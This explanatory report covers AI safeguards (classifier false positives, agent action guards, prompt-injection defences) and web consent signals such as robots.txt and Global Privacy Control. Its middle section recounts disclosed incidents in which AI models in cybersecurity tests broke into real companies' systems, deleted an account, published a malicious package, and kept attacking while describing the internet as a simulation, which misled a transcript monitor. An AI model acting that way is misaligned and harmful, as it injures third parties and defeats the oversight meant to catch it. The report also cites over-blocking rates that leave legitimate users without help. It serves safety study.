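*Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes the same problem for governments that filter internet traffic. If a filter's false-positive rate equals or exceeds the share of traffic it is meant to block, much of what it blocks will be innocent. In the example, the false-positive rate is 50 times that share.

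Whether 5,000 wrongful blocks are acceptable depends on how much harm the five missed requests could cause and on what happens to the people blocked. A provider might accept that many wrongful blocks to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent rude jokes. It could also respond to the first alarm with a closer check instead of a block, as Anthropic's two-stage system does.

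False alarms affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, reports false positives on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a PhD-level test. A system can therefore have a low average false positive rate across all traffic and still be nearly unusable for a working chemist. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so the mistakes were partly due to the classifier's limited ability.

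Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Its classifiers also block harmless or low-risk requests that are close to the forbidden ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Most blocked users get an answer from a less capable model, but Anthropic refuses some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced the false positives, but the safeguards still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

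OpenAI gave more weight to legitimate users in its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6. It wanted to make malicious use at scale harder while allowing everyday security work, partly because its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If either company wrongly blocks a biologist or security researcher, that person can do little except complain or use another model.

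### What an agent is allowed to touch

Classifiers of this kind mainly judge text, but an agent can also send money or delete files. Before the agent runs, its operator can limit the possible damage by giving it few tools and narrow credentials. Koch warns that filtering actions at runtime usually cannot make an agent safe if its access is too broad. For example, an agent that only compares prices doesn't need payment credentials, and without them it cannot send money, whatever it reads or infers.

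Useful agents still need some access, such as permission to send email, so operators also rely on guards that check each action.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao et al., 2025) tested how well models recognise risky actions on websites. Trained annotators explored 193 sites and labelled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk (such as adding an item to a shopping cart) or high-risk (such as deleting an account). The general-purpose models mostly caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. GPT-4o-mini caught 80% of them on one test set, but it classified only 58% of all actions in that set correctly.

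Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model on their data, which raised its recall on high-risk actions from 20% to 76% and its overall accuracy from 37% to 80%. The trained model caught 90% of high-risk actions on new websites in familiar categories, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the training data had left out. The researchers did not consider even 95% recall good enough for financial or legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would get through. The models also raised false alarms, for example by treating a "Checkout" button as a completed purchase.

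WebGuard contains no deliberate attacks. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Its guard model, TS-Guard, examines the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the next tool call before the call runs. Averaged over three attack tests and two agents, the success rate of attacks fell from about 70% to 5%. ToolSafe's often-quoted 65% reduction in harmful tool calls matches this fall in percentage points, but the relative reduction was more than 90%.

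The researchers also compared two responses to an alarm. The operator can end the task, or the guard can explain the problem and let the agent choose another step. The results below are for an agent using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks.

| Response to an alarm | Attackers' tasks completed | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
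| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Letting the agent continue doubled the useful work and added only 0.2 percentage points of risk. The earlier calculation, in which repeated attempts defeated a monitor that caught 99% of them, assumed an agent determined to take the forbidden action, whereas most of these agents returned to the user's task once the guard had explained the problem. The attacks also came from existing benchmarks, which were not designed to defeat this guard.

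False alarms explain much of the downside of ending the task. The published scores imply that TS-Guard wrongly flagged about 7% of safe steps in the AgentDojo records. If these errors were independent, an agent taking 20 safe steps would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one false alarm. GPT-4o, used as a guard, caught every unsafe step, but the scores imply that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

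*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer guard model reduced successful attacks by 77.3% relative to having no guard, while the agents' useful work fell by 2.8 percentage points. This relative reduction leaves nearly a quarter of successful attacks in place and is a different measure from ToolSafe's 65 points, so it is not necessarily a better result.

### The isolated tests that were online

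Network isolation cuts off an agent's access to outside networks, so no safeguard has to detect harmful connections. But a wrong setting can leave that access open without anyone noticing. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that this had happened in its own cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth in a fuller assessment in September. The cases involved seven test runs and four Claude models. Each model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts included a statement that the models had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also turned off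 its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as it normally does when measuring what a model can do.

In the earliest case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice machine unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration error had disabled the command to quit. After trying seven more times to give up and making other attempts to reach its target, it entered a real third party's system and read one person's information. The run ended only when it used up its computing allowance.

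In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

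An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. But when Anthropic reran it from that point, the model usually continued the attack.

The real companies' defences did not reliably raise an alarm. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and also missed the January case. After finding that case in August, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

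Anthropic tested what would have changed Opus 4.7's behaviour by rerunning it from points in the transcript with one piece of evidence added.

| Evidence added | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | about 23% |
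| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model's reasoning already described the company as real, so more evidence of that made little difference. Evidence that it lacked permission mattered much more, and most of the remaining contact after the notice involved only reading data. A clear sentence about which systems were off limits might have prevented this incident. But it would still have been an instruction to a model, and Mythos 5 responded differently to evidence. It repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning and kept attacking despite growing evidence that it was real, until Anthropic made that evidence unambiguous.

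Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. In September it also blamed the models for recklessness and for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents, but the open connection does not explain why some models continued after recognising that the systems were real.

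Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, but not well enough to make isolation unnecessary. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

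Isolation failed differently in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed on 21 July. According to Anthropic's July report, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment. The Claude models had instead found a connection already open. Checking the settings before each test would catch an open connection, but not an unknown flaw. In a third kind of case, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no failure of isolation.

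### Would the other layers have stopped them?

Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents to see what they would have caught.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's automatic check on each action | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
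| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had described the harm |

The classifiers did best, but they triggered on the instructions, before the models had acted. The instructions described a hacking exercise, which the classifiers normally block, so they would have stopped a properly isolated test as well. When Anthropic scored the actions alone, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the models' turns. Neither result shows that they can distinguish an attack on a practice machine from one on a real company.

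The transcript monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it treated the model's own account as true. The model's reasoning described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor classified the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But only the internal model's reasoning revealed its attack, so a monitor that couldn't see that text would have missed it.

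The combined protection from several layers depends on whether their errors are independent. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but may still miss nearly 10% if the same false statement misleads both. A network block does not have this problem because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The company had recently built them to detect escapes from test environments, so catching these known cases is weaker evidence than catching an unfamiliar one would be.

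### Hosting, and what remains after a model's release

A provider can run classifiers on every request only because every request reaches its servers. Hosting also lets it investigate and close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases show that Anthropic can act against misuse it detects, but not how much it missed.

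A provider that controls a limit can also loosen it for chosen customers, as Anthropic does for the US government with Claude Gov. Outsiders see only the system's answers, so they need other evidence, such as an attestation, to know which safeguards are running.

A provider loses most of this control if it publishes a model's weights or if someone steals them. It cannot see the requests people send to their own copies, or withdraw the model after discovering a dangerous ability. Each copy initially keeps its trained refusals, but whoever holds it can train them away. To keep its limits in force, a provider must therefore guard the weights. OpenAI strengthened the protection of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the measures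 include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.

Limits enforced by third parties still apply after a model is released for download. A bank still rejects a payment without a valid key, and PyPI can still remove a malicious package, no matter who runs the model that made it. The operator of a downloaded model can also add guards, such as the trained models that the WebGuard researchers, Zheng and colleagues, released for others to use. These guards can restrain the agent, but the operator can uninstall them at any time.

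## Consent to the use of published work

AI developers train their models largely on text and images that other people put on the web, usually without asking them. Website owners can object by posting an opt-out signal, a machine-readable request that the recipient can ignore. The most common is robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages particular crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) should avoid. According to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, the Dutch developer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994.

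### A request and a refusal

A well-behaved crawler requests robots.txt first, looks for the rules under its own name and skips the pages they list. A publisher can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off a whole site with two lines, one naming GPTBot and one disallowing "/". But the server doesn't check whether a crawler has read the file, so if GPTBot requested a disallowed page anyway, the server would send it.

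A server can also block crawlers. Before sending a page, it tries to identify the program requesting it from signs such as the program's stated name (its user agent), its network address or the way it moves through the site. If the server detects an unwanted crawler, it returns an error, a puzzle or fake content. This is access control, and it doesn't require the crawler operator's cooperation, but it works only if the server detects the crawler. A crawler that gives its name as Chrome and connects from a home address may still get the page.

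The two methods can even work against each other. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) surveyed the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November and obtained 6,368 readable robots.txt files. Of these, 16.8% disallowed GPTBot and 17.8% disallowed CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, which gives away copies of much of the web. Another 715 sites blocked access to the file. AnswerIndex first counted these sites as banning every crawler, then corrected itself, because under the robots.txt standard a crawler denied access to the file treats the site as having no restrictions.

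### How many crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tracked 130 self-identified bots on 36 websites over 40 days. On one site, they tested four versions of robots.txt, a baseline and three increasingly strict versions. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.618 when the file only specified a delay between requests to 0.314 when it allowed access to a single part of the site and 0.261 when it banned bots altogether. AI search crawlers were among the bots that rarely checked the file. The compliance averages come from one site, though, and cover many kinds of bots.

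For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two small websites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers, one by banning all bots and the other by naming each AI crawler. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven complied. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without checking the file.

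The researchers then asked AI assistants to open the banned pages. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed the ban. But ChatGPT's store also offered apps that used other companies' crawlers. Of 23 such crawlers, only one read the file and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it.

The least favourable figures come from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), which reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of that year, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit monitors bots for publishers and sells them tools for charging AI companies. Its business benefits from a high rate of non-compliance, which is a reason for caution but does not make the data wrong.

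According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages those sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. In *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) instead describes the 15% as a share of requests across European and North American sites. The two accounts cannot both be right, since they disagree on whether the figure is a share of bots or of requests and on which regions it covers.

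At the other extreme, Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports 98.5% compliance with robots.txt across more than 5,000 websites. Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files, so it also has a financial interest in the result.

| Source | Bots observed | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 130 self-declared bots of many kinds | How far each followed the rule in force | 0.618 for the mildest rule, 0.261 for a total ban |
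| Liu and colleagues | Nine AI crawlers that came unprompted | Whether each obeyed a ban | Seven obeyed |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 outside crawlers used by ChatGPT apps | Whether each obeyed a ban when a user asked for the page | One obeyed |
| TollBit, first half of 2026 | AI page fetchers on European sites | Any request for a disallowed page | About 15% reached one |
| Known Agents | All bots, including ordinary search engines | How often bots followed the rules | 98.5% |

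Much of the spread comes from sources using different denominators. Suppose 100 sites ban a bot, and it requests ten banned pages from each of 50 of those sites. It has ignored the bans at 50% of the sites that banned it. If it also made 9,500 permitted requests elsewhere, only 5% of its requests broke a rule. A newspaper editor deciding whether to rely on robots.txt needs the 50% figure, while an operator defending its record will prefer the 5% figure.

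The samples also differ. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* notes that TollBit's report covers 3,906 publishers, only 456 of them European. TollBit found that bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and DataDome, which sells protection against bots, did not see the same regional gap in AI scraping.

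Almost all these counts also depend on bots identifying themselves accurately. A scraper can use the name of a better-known bot, so that its requests are attributed to that bot, or pose as a human visitor and avoid being counted. Bypasses can also be counted only where a site has banned the bot. Only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data disallow Claude-User, which fetches pages for Anthropic's assistant, so a low number of bypasses there would be weak evidence that it respects bans.

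### When a person asks for the page

Publishers and AI companies disagree most about bots like ChatGPT-User, which load a page to answer a question somebody has just asked. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that visits by training crawlers fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits to fetch material for live answers rose by about 33%. The companies' stated positions, as Search Engine Journal and PPC Land report them, are incompatible.

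| Company | Position on pages fetched at a user's request |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The rules in robots.txt may not apply, because a user started the visit |
| Perplexity | Its fetcher generally ignores the file, for the same reason |
| Google | Such fetchers generally ignore the file, because a person requested the page |
| Anthropic | All three of its bots, including the one that fetches pages for users, respect the file |

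In December 2025, OpenAI removed language about complying with robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User. Liu and colleagues had found that the bot obeyed robots.txt when they tested it in November 2024, so the later bypasses may reflect a published change of policy. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised. This is fair to the publisher, but it does not show that OpenAI broke a promise.

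The case for OpenAI's view starts with web browsers, which have never checked robots.txt. If a person may open a page, it seems they should also be allowed to ask a program to open it and read out the relevant part. Publishers answer that they put the page online for people who would see the advertisements or subscribe. In TollBit's data, European publishers received one human visitor from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots.

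A lot depends on who chose the page. If a user pastes in an address and asks for a summary, the program does roughly what a browser does. If the user asks a general question and the assistant opens ten sites to answer it, the company's software chose the sources. The robots.txt standard does not clearly cover either case, and the companies that claim the exception apply it to both.

AI assistants may keep a copy of a fetched page after answering the user. TollBit's tests in 2025 suggested that ChatGPT kept a copy for 30 minutes and Gemini for 15, while Claude was still using one when the tests ended after 16 days. Liu and colleagues point out that fetched text could also end up in training data if a company trains on its users' conversations.

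### Blocking, and who can use it

Liu and colleagues measured how many sites block AI crawlers outright by visiting the 10,000 most popular sites twice, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. In October 2024, 1,433 sites blocked the named crawlers. Only 35 of those also named them in robots.txt, so counting robots.txt rules alone misses most of these blocks. The test could not detect sites that block by network address, so the true number was probably higher.

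Most sites have weak defences against bots in general. DataDome tested 21,491 sites by sending ten automated visitors to each, and 65.3% of the sites admitted all ten (Rijo, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, 2026). DataDome has a commercial interest in this result because it sells bot protection, but others could easily repeat a test of this kind.

Individual artists have fewer choices than large publishers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 of them, and over 97% wanted a way to keep crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services, and only the paid version of one service, Wix, let customers edit robots.txt. None of the Wix customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button for disallowing AI crawlers,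 and 17% of its artists had switched it on.

Squarespace told those artists that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models". The button only added crawler names to robots.txt, so Squarespace was presenting a request to other companies as a technical constraint. An artist who believed this would have had no reason to look for stronger protection.

Even a site that can block crawlers may lose too much by doing so. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler both to build a search index and to gather training data. If a newspaper blocks Googlebot, it disappears from Google's search results. Google instead lets sites disallow the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. No crawler uses that name, and the entry is only a request that Google not train on what Googlebot has collected. The site still has to let Googlebot in and trust Google to honor the request.

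Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20% of web domains, announced in July 2026 that from 15 September customers who blocked training would also block these combined crawlers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that the company dropped the plan before that date. Customers can still block the crawlers entirely, but a new setting, Disallow AI Training, lets them in for search and adds a no-training request to robots.txt. The same setting blocks crawlers that only gather training data, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It therefore places a technical constraint on OpenAI's training crawler but only asks Google not to train on the site. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, but fewer than 1% refuse search.

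### One newspaper's refusal

Suppose a local newspaper decides in December 2026 that no AI company may train on its articles. It disallows the AI crawlers in robots.txt and chooses Cloudflare's new setting. The server now refuses GPTBot's requests. Googlebot still collects every article, though Google is supposed to leave them out of training. Microsoft's crawler collects them too, but Microsoft does not plan to support the new instruction until early 2027.

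Copies of the newspaper's older articles already exist elsewhere. Common Crawl may have been copying them for years, and Liu and colleagues describe its archive as a very frequent source of AI training data. CCBot obeyed robots.txt in their tests, but a new rule affects only its future visits. A developer that downloads last year's archive never contacts the newspaper's server, so neither the robots.txt request nor the server's block affects it. The same is true of a developer that collects articles readers have pasted into forums. An article can exist at hundreds of addresses that the newspaper's robots.txt file doesn't cover.

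One proposed remedy is ai.txt, a file that a developer's software checks just before downloading images or other media for training, even if the list of links is old. The newspaper could then change its mind after a dataset's creators had catalogued its photographs. But this works only for developers that perform the check, and it does nothing about copies they have already downloaded.

During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the articles' text a little better. The trained model does not store each article as a file, but it may be able to reproduce passages, especially ones that appeared many times in the data. Deleting an article from the dataset does not change the current model, only those the company trains later.

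Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from the data $D$, and let $F$ be the newspaper's articles. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if

$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F)$$

The symbol in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution, since training involves chance. Nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen the articles. Retraining from the beginning without the articles meets this standard, but takes about as much computation as the first training run.

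A developer can reduce that cost by splitting the data in advance into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If the newspaper's articles are all in one part, the developer retrains only that model, for about a twentieth of the original cost. But a large model trained on all the data usually performs better than smaller ones combined, so developers have a strong reason not to do this. And if other websites quoted the newspaper, its text may be in all 20 parts.

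Approximate methods adjust the finished model's weights until it predicts the unwanted text badly, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. They require far less computation and can stop a model from reproducing an article, but they do not provide the guarantee in the formula. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed material by briefly training such models on related text, and sometimes just by storing the weights at lower precision. A model that no longer reproduces an article may therefore retain much of what it learned from that article.

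A developer that accepts the newspaper's late refusal can leave the articles out of its next model and filter long quotations out of the current model's answers. It might also use approximate unlearning, though the newspaper could not easily check the result. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot change the copies that other people hold.

### Clearer requests and verified names

A disallow rule on its own covers a crawler's visit to a page but not what happens to the page afterwards. To address this, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. The group has been drafting a shared vocabulary that would let a site owner permit search but refuse training. It has also been drafting ways to attach these preferences in robots.txt or in the header that a server sends with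 each page. A company that stores a page could also store the preference sent in its header. The drafts standardise how site owners state their preferences, but compliance is voluntary.

Cloudflare introduced its Content Signals Policy without waiting for a standard. The policy lets publishers state in robots.txt whether companies may use their content for AI training (Windows Central, *Cloudflare updates "robots.txt"*). In July 2026 Cloudflare added a field for how much a bot may keep. The strictest of its three levels lets the bot interact with a page but store nothing. The default lets it index the page, quote an excerpt and link back, and the loosest lets it summarise and reproduce the content. Cloudflare removes bots that abuse the signals from its list of verified bots.

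Cloudflare can apply that penalty only if it knows which bot it is dealing with. A user agent is only a name chosen by the bot's operator, and several AI companies do not publish the addresses their crawlers use. Cryptographic identification would solve this problem. The operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the website uses to check the signature. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. Sites could then admit signed crawlers they trust and treat unsigned requests with suspicion.

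A valid signature shows who sent the request, but not whether the operator will train on the page, and a scraper that wants to avoid identification can leave its requests unsigned. TollBit describes services that rent out browsers for AI agents to control, which look like human visitors in a site's logs and can sometimes solve the puzzles meant to stop bots. Perplexity's Comet browser appears to load pages from the user's own computer. TollBit wants governments to require automated visitors to identify themselves, since a voluntary scheme will mostly identify operators already willing to do so.

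Defaults may matter more than either improvement, given how few artists used Squarespace's button. Under Cloudflare's July plan, domains joining its network from 15 September would block training crawlers and user-requested fetchers by default on pages with advertisements. Site owners, who previously had to act to keep AI companies out, would then have to act to let them in.

Blocking also lets publishers sell access to their work. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, and that many of these sites belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI. Smaller sites can use services such as TollBit's, which send AI bots to a payment page. Cloudflare first let sites charge for each crawl, and in July 2026 it moved towards paying them when an AI answer uses their content. But an AI company has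 less reason to pay if it can get the same article free from an old archive or a disguised scraper.

### Opt-outs in European copyright law

In the European Union, an opt-out signal can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For work on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 4 does not protect a company that copies a work for commercial mining despite a valid reservation, so the company may be infringing copyright.

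The AI Act builds on this rule by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations. Liu and colleagues note that a draft of the act's code of practice went further and required signatories to follow robots.txt. They connect the act with a rise in restrictions on AI crawlers across popular sites in the months after August 2024, although the timing is weak evidence that the act caused the rise.

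The law leaves some of the newspaper's problems unsolved. Article 4 gives the choice to the rightsholder, but whoever runs the website controls robots.txt. For most artists in the survey of websites, that was a hosting company. A photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site cannot edit that site's file. If a company lawfully made copies in June, a reservation posted in December does not clearly make those copies unlawful. To enforce the right, the owner also has to find out that a developer used the work, which usually requires information only the developer has.

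Liu and colleagues contrast this with browser privacy signals, which visitors send to websites and which have stronger statutory support. They suggest that the lack of equally clear rules for creators may explain why no standard signal for AI permissions had emerged.

### What refusing costs

Publishers that refuse AI crawlers may lose readers. A study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, summarised by PPC Land, found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt. The drop appeared in data on human browsing, so missing bot visits do not fully explain it. Publishers that chose to block may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their traffic. Still, a loss of that size could outweigh whatever a small publisher might earn from licensing.

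Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* says small sites face a "Faustian bargain" in which they either let search companies train on their work or risk not being found. Cloudflare sells blocking tools, but its argument about competition is reasonable. A search company that sites already allow to crawl can train on what it collects, while a newcomer with a separate training crawler gets blocked and has a motive to disguise it. If a small site does allow crawlers, heavy crawling can overwhelm its server.

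Blocks hinder research because they rarely distinguish between companies and universities. Of the 10,000 sites that Liu and colleagues tried to test, 1,487 blocked their automated browser before they could measure anything. They had to exclude those sites, which probably included some of the best defended. They relied on Common Crawl's archive for the history of robots.txt and checked samples against the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages. In AnswerIndex's census, popular sites now disallow Common Crawl's bot more often than any other, so later researchers may find its archive less complete.

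Article 3 of the EU copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine lawfully accessible works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. But a server that returns an error to every unfamiliar bot also blocks bots covered by this exception. The newspaper could admit an archive's crawler by name and block GPTBot. It would then have to trust the archive to keep AI developers away from the copies, which is the problem it already has with Common Crawl.

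## Consent to the use of personal data, likeness and delegated authority

A web browser can attach a short signal to each page request, asking the site not to track the visitor or sell their data, much as publishers use robots.txt to make requests of crawlers. Do Not Track, introduced in 2009, relied on sites to comply voluntarily. Its successor, Global Privacy Control (GPC), has legal force in California and some other states. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much a legal duty affects compliance.

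### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Most major browsers supported Do Not Track, but the advertising industry largely ignored it. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, give several reasons. A 2013 California amendment required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal. The standard left companies to decide what "tracking" meant. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, advertisers objected that it expressed Microsoft's preference instead of the user's. Browser makers have since been removing the setting.

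GPC conveys a narrower request, that a site not sell or share the visitor's personal data or use the visitor's activity elsewhere to choose advertisements. The site may still record what the visitor does on its own pages. Since January 2021, California has required businesses covered by its privacy act to honour GPC. Colorado followed in July 2024, Connecticut and New Jersey in 2025, and Oregon in January 2026.

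In April 2026, about 388,000 sites, including Amazon and Spotify, hosted a small file saying they support Global Privacy Control (GPC), though the file doesn't prove that they act on the signal. Firefox offers GPC as a setting, and Brave and DuckDuckGo send it by default. From January 2027, California will require browser makers to offer such a signal. In a small survey for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on, and 81% understood what it does.

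Many sites do not comply with this legal duty. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, sent the signal to 11,708 sites and read the codes that sites use to tell their advertising partners whether a visitor has opted out. Of the sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one such code, 44% showed the visitor as opted out in every code in December 2023, and 45% did in April 2024.

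An earlier study found only 12% in August 2022, but it identified the sites subject to the law differently, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the improvement. Hausladen and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used none of the codes, so their compliance went unmeasured. A correct code shows only that the site passed the request on, and the advertising company that receives the request may continue collecting data.

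*PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) tested both signals on the same sites. In mid-2025 its software visited the sites from California and counted targeting cookies, small files that advertisers use to recognise a browser. Of the 915 sites that set any cookies, 552 belonged to businesses that the California act covers and 363 did not. The study also tested uBlock Origin, a browser extension that blocks known trackers without needing the site's cooperation.

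| Browser setting | Fall in all targeting cookies, covered sites | Same, other sites | Fall in targeting cookies set by outside companies, covered sites | Same, other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | 34% | 44% | 8% | 23% |
| Global Privacy Control | 55% | 56% | 41% | 34% |
| uBlock Origin | 83% | 93% | 87% | 93% |

GPC reduced targeting cookies by about the same proportion whether or not the law covered the site, so a site's own legal duty can't explain the whole effect. Sites outside the law may use the same advertising software as covered sites, and that software may respond to GPC everywhere. The law may have made more difference to cookies set by outside companies, which matter most for selling and sharing data. For these cookies, GPC's lead over Do Not Track was 33 percentage points on covered sites but only 11 on the others.

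That pattern is suggestive at best. The covered sites tend to belong to larger businesses with more complicated advertising arrangements. Each figure comes from a single round of visits, and cookies vary between visits, which might explain some of the 34% fall under Do Not Track. Only 2% of the covered sites' privacy policies promised to honour that signal. GPC is also more clearly defined than Do Not Track and arrived after advertisers had built tools for relaying opt-outs. The comparison therefore holds the websites and the form of the request roughly constant, but it doesn't separate the law's effect from everything else that changed.

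uBlock Origin did best because it needs no cooperation from the website. But a site can also send data to an advertiser directly from its own server, as Zimmeck and colleagues point out, and a browser extension cannot see or block that transfer. A legal duty can cover it.

Promises to honour GPC were also unreliable. Of the 110 covered sites that claimed to respect the signal but still set targeting cookies after receiving it, 43 (39%) showed no reduction in those cookies. The 110 exclude sites that removed all their targeting cookies, which is the best possible response. Among all 151 sites that made the claim and had cookie data, the share is 28%. Dawoud and colleagues do not treat these cases as proven violations, because the act regulates the sale and sharing of data, and a cookie is only a common first step towards either.

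In March 2026 the privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites with Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser opt-out signal, switched on. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*, 55% of the sites set advertising cookies anyway. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that tracking continued in 86% of cases for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies serve operational purposes. WebXray markets its tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, as *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes, so it benefits from finding violations.

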